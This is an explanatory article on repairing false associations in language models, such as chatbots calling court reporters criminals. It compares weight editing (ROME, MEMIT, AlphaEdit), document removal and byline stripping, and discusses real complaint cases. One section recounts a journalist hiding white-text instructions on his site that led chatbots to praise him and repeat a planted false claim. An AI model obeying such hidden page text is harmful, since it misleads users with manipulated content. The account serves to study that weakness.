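# Correcting one false association in a language model: editing the weights, removing the source documents, or changing their metadata

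## What a false association is and three ways to correct one

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a large collection of documents, from which it learns grammar, style and many claims about the world, including claims about people. Some of these claims are false. A model can learn a false claim from a false document, but it can also form one from documents that are true. For example, a newspaper might print a court reporter's name above hundreds of accurate trial reports. A model trained on those reports can associate the name with the crimes and tell users that the reporter is a convict, as chatbots have done with real reporters.

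A developer who wants to repair one such error can edit the weights that encode the false association, retrain the model without the reports, or keep the reports but remove the name from them. With each method, the hard part is correcting the false claim without changing anything else.

### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A model consists mostly of weights, numbers that set how strongly the units of a neural network act on one another and that are adjusted during training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training, pretraining, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad general information. Developers then refine the base model with methods such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific dataset. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds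 of millions of dollars, so retraining one is rarely a minor decision.

No one types a fact into the weights during any of this. Facts get in as by-products of prediction. A document reaches the model as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure nudges the weights so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. If θ stands for the weights and x₁, x₂, … for the tokens, pretraining tries to make this sum small over the whole collection:

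−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The formula has no term for truth or for who did what to whom. The model can use anything in the earlier text that helps to predict the later text, including an author's name at the top of a page.

### How true reports teach a false claim

Mara Lindt is an invented court reporter. The training collection contains 400 trial reports with her byline, the line that names the author. In 25 of them her name also appears in the body, for example because a defendant shouted at her in the corridor. Another 30 pages, all by other people, mention her in places such as a staff list, a prize announcement and the programme of a journalism conference. None of these 430 documents states that she committed a crime, but in the 400 trial reports her name comes before words like "stabbing" and "sentenced", so her name helps predict those words.

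A single report has very little effect on what a model learns. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented entities into the data. In some runs they did this ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps. After each exposure, the probability of the correct words jumped, then fell part of the way back, and the small gains that remained accumulated. Exact repeats produced bigger jumps than paraphrases but also faster forgetting. Lindt's reports are all different, and the model may well forget any single trial in them, but her name appears near the vocabulary of the criminal courts 400 times, so that association can build up.

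How often a subject and an answer appear in the same passage seems to matter more than how famous the subject is. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) pretrained 12 small models on English Wikipedia after marking every mention of every person, place and organisation they could identify. They then compared five possible predictors of whether a model would answer a factual question correctly. The best predictor was the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer, which did better than page views. For facts that came up often, correct answers also went with a higher share of passages that name both outright, as a byline always names its author, instead of using "he" or "the team". These are correlations in models with at most a billion weights, and Gottesman and colleagues call for experiments that change the mentions and measure the effect. They also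 cut long documents into separate passages, so a byline could only act as a clue within the passage that contained it.

Researchers usually write an association as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). Mara Lindt's reports repeatedly put her name (s) and murder (o) on the same page. The true relation between them is "reported on", but the model produces "convicted of", which no document says about her. It presumably does this because a name that appears near a murder usually belongs to someone who had a part in it.

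That a model can hold a pairing without much of a relation is something Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, showed with invented facts, for example that the capital of Andoria is Copperton. They fine-tuned several models on ten phrasings of each fact and measured two ratios:

comparison ratio = p(o | s, r) / p(o′ | s, r)

negation ratio = p(o | s, r) / p(o | s, not r)

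Here o′ is another object of the same kind, such as a different city. The comparison ratio was high, as desired. The negation ratio stayed close to 1, so "Copperton" was about as probable after "the capital city of Andoria is not" as after "is". An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way answered every simple question correctly, but only 38.8% of the questions that required it to combine two of the new facts. When the training text connected the entities only indirectly, accuracy on these two-fact questions rose to 92.5%.

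The same probe would work on Lindt. If "murder" is as likely after "Mara Lindt was not convicted of" as after "Mara Lindt was convicted of", the model has learned to associate her name with the word rather than learned a claim about her. It would still state the claim when asked. But Zhang and colleagues studied fine-tuning on only a few dozen facts, and they suggest that models may learn common facts properly because pretraining text is far more varied. Four hundred varied reports could therefore teach the model something more robust than an association between a name and a word.

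A spurious association is one that a model learned from co-occurrence in its training text, even though the claim it implies is false. The term comes from statistics, where a correlation is spurious if it is a coincidence or if a third factor causes it. In Lindt's case, the third factor is her job, which is why her name appears on the same page as the crimes.

A model can learn false associations even from data without errors. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained models on error-free biographies of invented people, in which the surname determined an attribute, such as the birthplace, with probability ρ, and the attribute was otherwise random. It also trained them to answer "I don't know" about people who had not appeared in training. As ρ rose, the models gave that answer less often and recalled the people who had appeared less well. Increasing their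 size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help. The paper also found that GPT-5 and other large models of 2025 gave more confident and more consistent answers, even wrong ones, when more Wikipedia articles mentioned the subjects of the question and the answer together. The parallel with Lindt is loose, because the errors about invented people were guesses from the surnames of people absent from training, whereas Lindt's name appears throughout the data. But the results do suggest that a model's confidence about her would be a poor guide to whether it is right.

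### The three corrections in symbols

Let D be the training documents, S the source documents within D (here Lindt's 400 reports), and θ = Train(D) the weights that result. The corrections produce new weights θ′ as follows:

- Knowledge edit: θ′ = θ + Δ
- Removal: θ′ = Train(D ∖ S), where D ∖ S means D without S
- Metadata change: θ′ = Train((D ∖ S) ∪ S°), where S° is the same reports without their bylines

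A knowledge edit acts on the stored link by making a small change Δ to the trained model's weights. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes the practice as changing the output for a chosen prompt from an undesired object to a desired one. The edit leaves in place the effect that the reports had on the rest of the weights during training.

Removing the source documents eliminates the cause of the false association, but it also eliminates whatever else the model would have learned from the 400 reports about judges, sentencing and the town's geography. Unlearning is further training of the finished model, meant to approximate the same result with less compute than a full retraining.

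Metadata is information about a document, such as its author, date or web address. Changing it can remove the cue that links a name to a text, which in this case is Lindt's byline. Without the byline, the model still trains on the full text of every trial report, but Lindt's name appears only where the report itself contains it. However, this also removes the best evidence in the data that she is a reporter.

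| Correction | Trial reports in the data that name Lindt | All documents in the data that name Lindt |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a knowledge edit | 400 | 430 |
| Removal of all 400 reports | 0 | 30 |
| Removal of the 95% that a search finds | 20 | 50 |
| Bylines stripped from all 400 reports | 25 | 55 |

A slightly incomplete removal leaves 20 reports in which her name appears alongside a crime, and stripping every byline leaves 25. The 25 may be more harmful because they have her name in the middle of the events, where it could look more like a participant's name than it would in a byline.

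The 95% may be too high. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) searched training collections for the words of songs and books and found them far outside the obvious copies. Lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in at least 147 documents of one collection, and elsewhere in a code file and a sandwich review. Their exact search gives a lower bound, because a change in spacing or capitals breaks a match. Searching for a name can also return false matches. When Gottesman and colleagues searched for entities by all their known aliases, ignoring capitals, the share of correct hits fell as low as 27% as they went deeper into the results. A search for "M. Lindt" would miss the reprints signed "ML" and return unrelated Lindts. Stripping bylines depends on the same search, because a byline has to be found before it can be removed.

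### What counts as a correct result

Removal has a clear standard, at least in theory: the counterfactual model that would have resulted had the developer never used the source documents. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term "machine unlearning" should refer only to this standard. Because training involves chance, two runs on the same data give different weights, so their definition compares distributions of models. Exact unlearning requires the updated model to have the same distribution as Train(D ∖ S), where D is the training data and S is the set of source documents. Approximate unlearning allows a distance of up to τ between the two distributions.

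Retraining meets the standard by construction, provided S is complete. If the search missed 20 reports, the developer has built the counterfactual model for only the other 380. The standard is harder to meet with unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason: for methods that use only the documents to be forgotten, the outcome depends on the order of the model's earlier training stages.

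The standard does not require the model's answers to be true. Yoon and colleagues concede that a retrained model may still give the unwanted answer if the remaining documents support it, and may invent an answer if they support none. A model with only 30 pages to draw on might call Lindt a reporter or might guess, and either would count as a faithful removal. Yoon and colleagues reply that factual accuracy is a separate goal, which is fair as a definition but does little to help Lindt if the model still describes her incorrectly.

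An edit cannot be judged by how closely it matches a model retrained without the offending documents, because an edit adds information. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) notes that editing methods need access to the correct facts, while removal needs only the offending documents. If an edit makes the model correctly answer "court reporter" where the retrained model would have guessed, the edited model is closer to the truth but further from the retrained model. An edit therefore has to be judged against the facts.

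There is not always a true fact to replace the false one. Hase and colleagues point out that a correction of the form "it is not the case that X" leaves many possibilities open. For example, knowing that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street would not tell us where they live instead. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes edits that replace one object with another (o → o*) from edits that fill an empty place (∅ → o*). Lindt has no convictions, so correcting the claim about her requires o → ∅, which is neither. In practice an editor would probably write in a different fact, such as (Mara Lindt, occupation, court reporter), and hope that it displaces the false one. But a person can be both a reporter and a convict, so the new fact does not logically rule out the old claim.

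Changing the metadata also has no ready-made standard for judging the result. The documents should still influence everything except the false association, so a model that never saw them is the wrong comparison.

### Five tests

Because the three corrections change different things, it helps to ask the same questions about each, most of which come from research on editing. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used 10,000 records, each with a statement to edit, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact, to obtain three separate scores.

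Efficacy is whether the model outputs the corrected answer for the prompt that the correction targeted. For example, it should now complete "Mara Lindt is known for" with "court reporting". Removing the source documents doesn't supply a new answer, so the first check for that method is whether the false answer is gone.

Generalisation measures whether the correction still holds when the question is reworded. Neither "Who is Mara Lindt?" nor "Tell me about the Lindt case" should lead the model to associate her with the murders again.

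Locality is whether facts that should stay the same do. After the correction, the model should still identify the man who committed the stabbing and still describe other court reporters as court reporters. Meng and colleagues call this specificity. Names for these tests vary between papers. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) scores "reliability", its name for efficacy, alongside generalisation, locality and "portability", which overlaps with the next test.

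Ripple effects are changes in related facts, both those that should follow from a correction and those that should not. If a model comes to place the footballer Lionel Messi in a new team, his league and country of residence may have to change too. Cohen and colleagues check facts up to two steps away from the edit, under six headings:

- logical consequences of the new fact, such as that siblings are siblings of each other
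- combinations of the new fact with facts about the new object
- combinations with facts about other subjects that lead to the edited one
- other names for the same subject
- other correct objects of the same relation, which should survive
- other relations of the same subject, which should not move

Correcting the false association about Lindt should remove the invented prison term along with the invented conviction, and the correction should also apply to "M. Lindt". It should not change what the model says about her employer or birthplace. That last requirement could equally count as locality, and benchmarks differ in how they classify it.

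A correction is durable if it survives further training. Developers often fine-tune models, usually for reasons unrelated to any one fact. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), fine-tuning on unrelated common-sense questions generally weakened earlier edits, although in one setting it made some failed edits start to work. The error about Lindt could return in two ways. The old link may have survived in the weights, so that a little training on almost anything could bring it back. Or later training data may again include her reports with their bylines, from which even a model that never had the link could learn it.

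## Cases: chatbots that confused reporters with their stories

Mara Lindt's closest real counterpart is Martin Bernklau, a journalist in Tübingen, Germany, who covered the local courts for decades before he turned to the arts. In 2024 he typed his name and home town into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to see how his articles were doing online. Copilot's answers falsely presented him as the perpetrator of serious crimes whose trials he had covered, and added his address and telephone number.

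### Martin Bernklau and Copilot

Bernklau went to the public prosecutor and a data protection office. The prosecutor declined to press charges because no real person had written the accusations, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. The data protection office contacted Microsoft, and the claims disappeared. They reappeared three days later, according to a transcript of a German television report on the video platform alugha.

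Simon Thorne, a lecturer in computing at Cardiff Metropolitan University, wrote in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) that Microsoft then prepared an automatic response to questions about the case, which explained the error and cleared Bernklau. Later that year, Bernklau told an Australian television journalist, in an interview available on Dailymotion, that Copilot now returned nothing for his name. This stopped the false claims but also hid the arts reviews he had originally been looking for.

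A lawyer told the journalist that a lawsuit would be expensive and that its length and outcome were uncertain. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported in May 2026 that his attempt at legal action had initially failed, but did not name a court.

The Lindt example illustrates Thorne's explanation of the error, which assumes that the training data included Bernklau's articles. Thorne concluded that a permanent fix would require removing Bernklau's name from the articles, a method examined in later experiments on metadata. He did not test the explanation or the fix.

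There is a second possible explanation. Bernd Korz, alugha's founder, pointed out in the television report that Copilot combines results from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, with a language model. Such a system first searches the web and then gives the model the text of the pages it found, together with the user's question. If q is the question, a the answer, R the retrieved text and θ again the weights, the probability of an answer is:

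- without search: p(a | q; θ)
- with search: p(a | q, R; θ)

In the first case, a link between Bernklau and the crimes can only come from the weights. In the second, it can also come from R, for example from an old trial report with his byline. The false answer could then disappear because the search returned different pages, even if the weights had not changed.

The answers don't show whether the error came from retrieved reports or from the model's training. They included details such as an age and a district, which a model could copy from a retrieved report more easily than it could recall them from one trial among hundreds, but chatbots also make up such details.

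After the German broadcaster SWR covered Bernklau's case, a writer at The Decoder asked Copilot about him, and it correctly answered that a chatbot had falsely accused him. Perplexity, an AI search engine from a different company, gave much the same answer from the same SWR article. Microsoft had no role in Perplexity's answer, so search probably needed only a single new page to produce it. Copilot's improvement may therefore have been due as much to SWR's article as to Microsoft's prepared response. Copilot also cited several videos unrelated to Bernklau, so the sources listed under an answer are a poor guide to where it came from.

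A similar error in Australia involved far less text. In 2025 a graphic designer illustrated a Sydney Morning Herald story about an old murder case, and the newspaper printed the usual credit. Google's AI summary named the designer as the alleged murderer, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). Google quickly corrected the error. The model probably received the story through search and gave the illustrator's name the wrong role. A link built up over hundreds of documents is an unlikely explanation, because the error involved one credit on one story.

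### Kevin Roose and the hidden text

In February 2023, New York Times reporter Kevin Roose published an article about a two-hour conversation in which "Sydney", a persona of Bing's chatbot, tried to break up his marriage. The article went viral, and many other outlets wrote about it.

For months afterwards, readers sent Roose screenshots of chatbots responding to his name with hostility. In his later account, quoted by Longreads, a user asked a version of Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about Roose "these days", and it replied with a rant of several paragraphs that ended with "I hate Kevin Roose." Llama 3 had no connection to Bing and came out more than a year after the Sydney article.

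Roose's theory is that coverage of Sydney entered the training data of later models, which learned to associate his name with the end of a prominent chatbot. The Llama 3 answer is the best evidence for this, since models from different companies train on much of the same web text. It is still weak evidence, because a chatbot asked about its feelings may play a part, and readers are much more likely to send in a rant than a polite answer.

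Roose's problem also differs from Bernklau's in that the underlying association is true. Roose did write the article, and it did damage Sydney's reputation. The tone was wrong, so an editor has no false triple to replace.

To change the chatbots' answers, Roose then took advice from AI experts. On his own website he hid messages to chatbots, some in code and some in white letters that human visitors could not see, which asked for flattering descriptions of him. The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* reports that within days chatbots were praising him and leaving out the negative coverage unless a user asked for it. Roose said he could not rule out a coincidence.

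He had, however, planted a false claim in the hidden text that could be traced back to him, which was that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT's answer included this claim but labelled it as humorous and untrue. Nobody else had a reason to publish it, so ChatGPT almost certainly got it from his website. The praise also appeared within days, too soon for a new round of pretraining, so search explains the change much better than new weights do.

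His theory about where the hostility came from could still be right. The old association may have been in the weights all along, outweighed by the friendly text in R. If so, deleting that hidden text could bring the hostility back. Mark Riedl, whom Roose interviewed for The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024), described the more lasting route, in which web text that a model has memorised is "memorialized in the language model". The moon sentence could reach users without being memorised.

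### What companies do when someone complains

Few people can plant hidden text, so most complain to the company. The clearest account of what a company then offers comes from noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation. In April 2024 it filed a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected.

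According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused the man's request, saying it could not correct the data. It could filter or block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. As a correction, this has poor locality, because it removes every true fact about him along with the false birthday.

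OpenAI also has a form for requesting the removal of personal data. According to the form's text, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*, OpenAI weighs privacy against public interests such as access to information and does not guarantee removal.

noyb's second complaint, in March 2025, concerned a far worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer falsely described him as a convicted murderer, while getting the number and sex of his children and his home town right. OpenAI's response, in BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, was that the case involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models.

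noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) adds that ChatGPT had meanwhile begun to search the web when users asked about people, and that it no longer repeated the claim about Holmen. So at least two things changed at once, the model and its access to the web, and either could explain the better answer. noyb suspects that the false information may still be in the model and argues that only retraining the entire model could make its removal certain. It asked the Norwegian data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model.

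The two sides disagree about what counts as a repair. According to noyb, the GDPR covers data inside a system as much as data shown to users, so a company may not simply hide a false statement that it still processes internally. This argument assumes that the system stores a falsehood that can be deleted, which is doubtful in Holmen's case because noyb mentions no document that connected him with a murder. ChatGPT may have generated the story when he asked, in which case there would be no source documents to remove and perhaps no particular association to edit.

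German courts have so far examined outputs. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against Elon Musk's company xAI over a false statement that its chatbot Grok had posted about the association Campact (Hogan Lovells, *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*). A ruling by the Munich Regional Court (LG München I, 2026) is more detailed. Two related publishing companies had sued Google because its AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, connected them with fraud and subscription traps. The overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about another company.

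The Munich judgment contains an unusually precise record of how such an error behaves:

- On 20 and 26 January 2026, according to the publishers, searches produced the false text.
- On 2 February their lawyers sent Google a warning letter.
- On 10 February, again according to the publishers, a search still produced much the same text.
- Later searches produced different text, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

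Google attributed the change to a revision "through machine learning" and argued that there was no longer any danger of repetition. The court still granted most of the injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It treated the overviews as Google's own statements rather than links to other people's statements. Google has said it will appeal, according to UTS.

The order forbids Google to spread the claims but doesn't specify how, so Google could comply with either a filter or a change to the weights. The order is somewhat encouraging for Bernklau because the lack of a human author did not protect Google. But his failed complaint was a criminal one, and the Munich case was a civil dispute brought by companies. OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) describes another lawsuit, brought by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who lost a concert after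 a Google summary falsely identified him as an offender.

### Why a changed answer does not show a changed association

For each improvement in these cases, there is an explanation that leaves the weights alone.

| What changed | Possible explanation with the same weights |
|---|---|
| The claims about Bernklau disappeared | Microsoft filtered the answers |
| The claims returned after three days | The filter missed a new wording, or the search returned other pages |
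| Copilot correctly explained the error | Microsoft had prepared the answer, or the search found SWR's report |
| Copilot returned nothing for Bernklau's name | Microsoft blocked the name |
| Chatbots praised Roose | The search found his hidden text |
| ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer | ChatGPT searched the web before answering |
| Google's overview distinguished the publisher from the other firm | The search returned other pages, or Google changed the model's instructions |

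These explanations are possible but unproven. Microsoft might also have changed the weights, and a user would see the same answer. For the same reason, the return of the claims about Bernklau is not evidence that an edit wore off or that the model relearned the error from new training data.

Sometimes the error clearly comes from the retrieved page. In August 2026 vandals changed the Wikipedia page of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Google's search and information panel showed that he was dead. Google and Wikipedia then corrected and protected the sources, according to OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026). Repairing the page is the obvious remedy for such an error, and editing a model would be pointless.

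An accurate page is harder to deal with. Clayton Utz's *It's not a lie, says generative AI* recounts that after ChatGPT invented an accusation against the law professor Jonathan Turley, Bing repeated it and cited as proof the article in which Turley complained about it. SWR's report on Bernklau was the same sort of document but had the opposite effect. A published correction can evidently improve a model's answers or reinforce the error, depending on how the model handles it.

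Even an error from retrieval involves the weights, because the model uses them to work out who did what in the retrieved text. A model that mistakes a byline for a defendant's name could do so with any court reporter, so correcting what it has stored about Bernklau would not stop it from misreading bylines.

Some cases do suggest that the error came from the weights. In 2023 ChatGPT described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a convicted criminal, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. As with Bernklau, accurate reports would have mentioned his name alongside a crime. According to noyb, ChatGPT began searching the web for information about people after the Holmen incident, so retrieval is a less likely cause here. Hood considered suing but decided against it, largely because of the cost, and no court examined how the error arose.

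These cases show that chatbots from several companies make this kind of mistake, and that it can persist or return after a complaint. We cannot determine from them how common the mistake is, because nobody counts the court reporters whom chatbots describe correctly. We also cannot determine which correction works best, because no two corrections were tried on the same error under the same conditions.

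A developer with full access could find the cause fairly easily. It would switch off the filters and the search, then ask the unchanged model about Bernklau many times in different words. Chatbot answers vary partly at random, so one correct answer proves little. Any false claims that appeared would have to come from the weights. The developer would then supply Bernklau's trial reports as retrieved text, once with the bylines and once without. If the claims appeared only with the bylines, the model would be misinterpreting the retrieved text.

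## Inside the model: what a weight edit overwrites and what it leaves

Researchers who edit a model know exactly which weights they changed, so they can test what happened to the old association. In the chatbot cases, outsiders could not tell whether a company had changed any weights.

Most weight-editing methods follow an approach called locate-then-edit. They find the weights that contribute most to producing a fact, then compute a small change to them. The approach goes back to ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), published by Meng and colleagues in 2022. Later methods have changed how the edit is computed more than where it is made. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), mainstream methods still edit the same kind of matrix as ROME and look for the fact at the last token of the subject's name.

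### Finding the fact with causal tracing

Meng and colleagues developed ROME on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Like most language models, it is a transformer, which processes text through a stack of layers. At each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and each layer adds two further lists to it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

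Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward part works on each token separately. Information moves only from left to right, so when the model processes "Lindt" in "Mara Lindt was convicted of", it cannot use the words "was convicted of".

Causal tracing measures which hidden states matter for a fact. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

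1. In the clean run, the researcher stores all the hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher sets one hidden state back to its value from the clean run.

If "Seattle" becomes more likely again in the third run, the restored state carried information about the answer. The size of the recovery is the indirect effect:

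indirect effect = p(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − p(Seattle | noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of these points. Restoring only the feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers then copies the information to the end of the prompt.

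### Computing the change

A feed-forward layer contains two matrices. The first helps turn the hidden state into a list of numbers k, called the key. The second, W, turns the key into another list, the value v = Wk, which the layer adds to the hidden state. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which the key represents the subject and the value represents facts about it.

To edit a fact about Mara Lindt, ROME first needs her key, k*. It runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end with her name and averages the keys at the last token. It then searches for v*, a value that would make the new object likely after the prompt, such as "court reporting" after "Mara Lindt is known for". So far no weight has changed. Finally, ROME adds this matrix to W:

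Δ = (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

- W is the second matrix before the edit.
- k* is the subject's key and v* is the value that should go with it.
- v* − Wk* is the difference between the desired value and the present one.
- C = KKᵀ, where K has one key per column, records which directions keys usually point in. ROME estimates it from a sample of Wikipedia text.
- ᵀ turns a column into a row, and ⁻¹ marks the inverse of a matrix.

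Multiplying Δ by k* cancels the denominator and leaves v* − Wk*, so the edited matrix W + Δ returns exactly v* for Lindt's key. Of all the edits with this result, Δ changes the sampled keys' values least, as measured by squared error. Δ is "rank-one", meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this structure can reveal the edited layer.

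The search for v* also penalizes changes to how the model continues "Mara Lindt is a". This penalty makes sense for the invented facts used to test ROME, because the Space Needle should still be a tower after an edit moves it to Paris. It could do harm in Lindt's case, because a model with the false association may well continue "Mara Lindt is a" with "convicted murderer". The penalty would then help preserve the error that the edit is meant to remove.

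### How the change spreads to other keys

W serves every subject, so a change made for one key also affects others. For any other key k, the formula gives:

Δk = (v* − Wk*) × share, where share = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let C be the identity matrix, which drops out of the formula, and let Lindt's key be k* = (1, 0). Suppose another court reporter has the key (0.6, 0.8). His share is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the edit changes his value by 60% as much as Lindt's. If it adds (2, −1) to Lindt's value, it adds (1.2, −0.6) to his. Later layers determine whether this changes any answer about him.

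C can reduce the spillover. If the second reporter's key k is so common in the Wikipedia sample that C becomes the identity matrix plus 9kkᵀ, his share of the change falls to 9%. But Lindt's key must still receive the full change, so the edit shifts towards directions that are less common in the sample. A third person with the key (0.8, −0.6) now receives 118% of the change, up from 80% under the identity matrix. The method thus protects subjects whose keys resemble those in Wikipedia text at the expense of others, who may well include a local reporter's colleagues.

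Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts. Their method, MEMIT, puts the new keys and values into matrices K₁ and V₁, with one column per fact:

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is a scaled version of C, and the scale sets how much the old keys count relative to the new ones. MEMIT finds the best compromise between the old and new associations, so the new values may not come out exactly. It divides the change among several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave 96.7% of the new answers correctly, compared with 21.0% when the researchers applied ROME to the same facts one after another. For a single fact, the main difference between the two methods is that MEMIT changes more layers.

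MEMIT weighs the old associations against the new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed protecting a chosen set of old keys completely. Let K₀ be the matrix of these keys. AlphaEdit multiplies the change by a projection matrix P, which removes every direction that the protected keys use. Then ΔPK₀ = 0, and therefore:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In the two-number example, protecting the second reporter leaves only the direction (0.8, −0.6) for the edit. The shares below assume that each method produces the whole change for Lindt's key, though in practice AlphaEdit only approximates this.

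| Method | Lindt's key (1, 0) | Second key (0.6, 0.8) | Third key (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, C = identity | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| ROME, second key common in the sample | 100% | 9% | 118% |
| Projection that protects the second key | 100% | 0% | 125% |

The guarantee covers only the keys in K₀, which in practice come from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. It is also approximate, because almost no direction in a real model is completely unused, and Fang and colleagues treat nearly unused directions as free. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed most of the original results in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They also found that the locality score of Llama 3 (8 billion weights) fell from 89.5% to 69.0% after 2,000 edits. Performance held until about 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Someone correcting one false association would make far fewer edits, but the correction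 could still change facts that share the edited key.

### One person, nearly one key

Other facts about Mara Lindt are the hardest to protect. The prompts "Mara Lindt was convicted of" and "Mara Lindt was born in" are identical up to the end of her name, so they produce the same key there, and the share is 100% whatever C is. AlphaEdit cannot separate the two facts either. If K₀ contained Lindt's key to protect her birthplace, P would reduce every change at that key to zero, which would also block any edit of her conviction.

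The new value v* must therefore correct one answer about Mara Lindt without changing the others, such as her birthplace, employer and age. However, the search for v* tests only the edited prompt and "Mara Lindt is a".

In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) gave MEMIT batches of invented facts about one "John Smith", then the same facts spread over different people. With ten facts about Smith, fewer than half of the edits succeeded, while batch size made almost no difference when each fact was about a different person. At 100 facts, MEMIT's success rate in Llama 3 was 38% for the single person and 99% for different people. Computing one joint value for all of Smith's facts raised the 38% to 71%, which supports the explanation that the edits had conflicted because they shared a single key.

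The same conflict arises when the edits come one at a time. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found that an early edit scored much lower if the last edit in a series concerned the same subject. If an editor corrected Lindt's conviction, then her prison term and then her occupation, the third edit could damage the first.

A correction may not reach every question about Mara Lindt, because words before her name affect the key and a reversed question may not contain her name at all. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) describes edits in ordinary left-to-right models as reachable from near-copies of the edited prompt, but not reliably from paraphrases or reversed questions. After a successful edit of "Mara Lindt was convicted of", the model might still answer "Who carried out the stabbing?" with her name.

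Guo and colleagues compared this with diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In these models, the wording of the relation enters the subject's key in the first layer. When they fitted an edit to several wordings and to both directions, correct answers to reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA-8B. Published editors for left-to-right models had raised accuracy on such questions by less than three points.

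### No true object to write

ROME's search for v* needs a target object. Lindt has no convictions, so an editor has to change the task.

The editor could write in a word such as "nothing". The search can find a value that makes this word likely after "Mara Lindt was convicted of", but that gives the model a new word to produce and may not affect its answer to "How long was her sentence?". If the editor writes in her occupation instead, the new value also reaches the question about convictions, because the prompts about her occupation and her convictions share a key. But the search did not test the question about convictions, so the edit could lower the probability of "murder" there, raise it or leave it unchanged.

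A third option is to make the old object o less likely without naming a new one, by finding weights that minimise p(o | s, r). Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this variant in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* under the name "Fact Erasure". Erasure fits Lindt's case better, but it does not control what replaces "murder". Few things other than a crime can follow "was convicted of", so the model could produce "fraud" or "manslaughter" instead. An editor can also try to make the model refuse to answer, which belongs with the unlearning experiments.

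Most of the evidence on editing comes from cases where a new object replaces the old one. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 invented replacements, to test ROME. An edit succeeds on CounterFact if the new object becomes more likely than the old one, so the test is undefined for a correction with no new object. Even when there is a new object, Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will generate further plausible claims with no basis in evidence. For example, a model edited to remove Lindt's conviction might invent an acquittal.

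### Edits that work in the wrong layer

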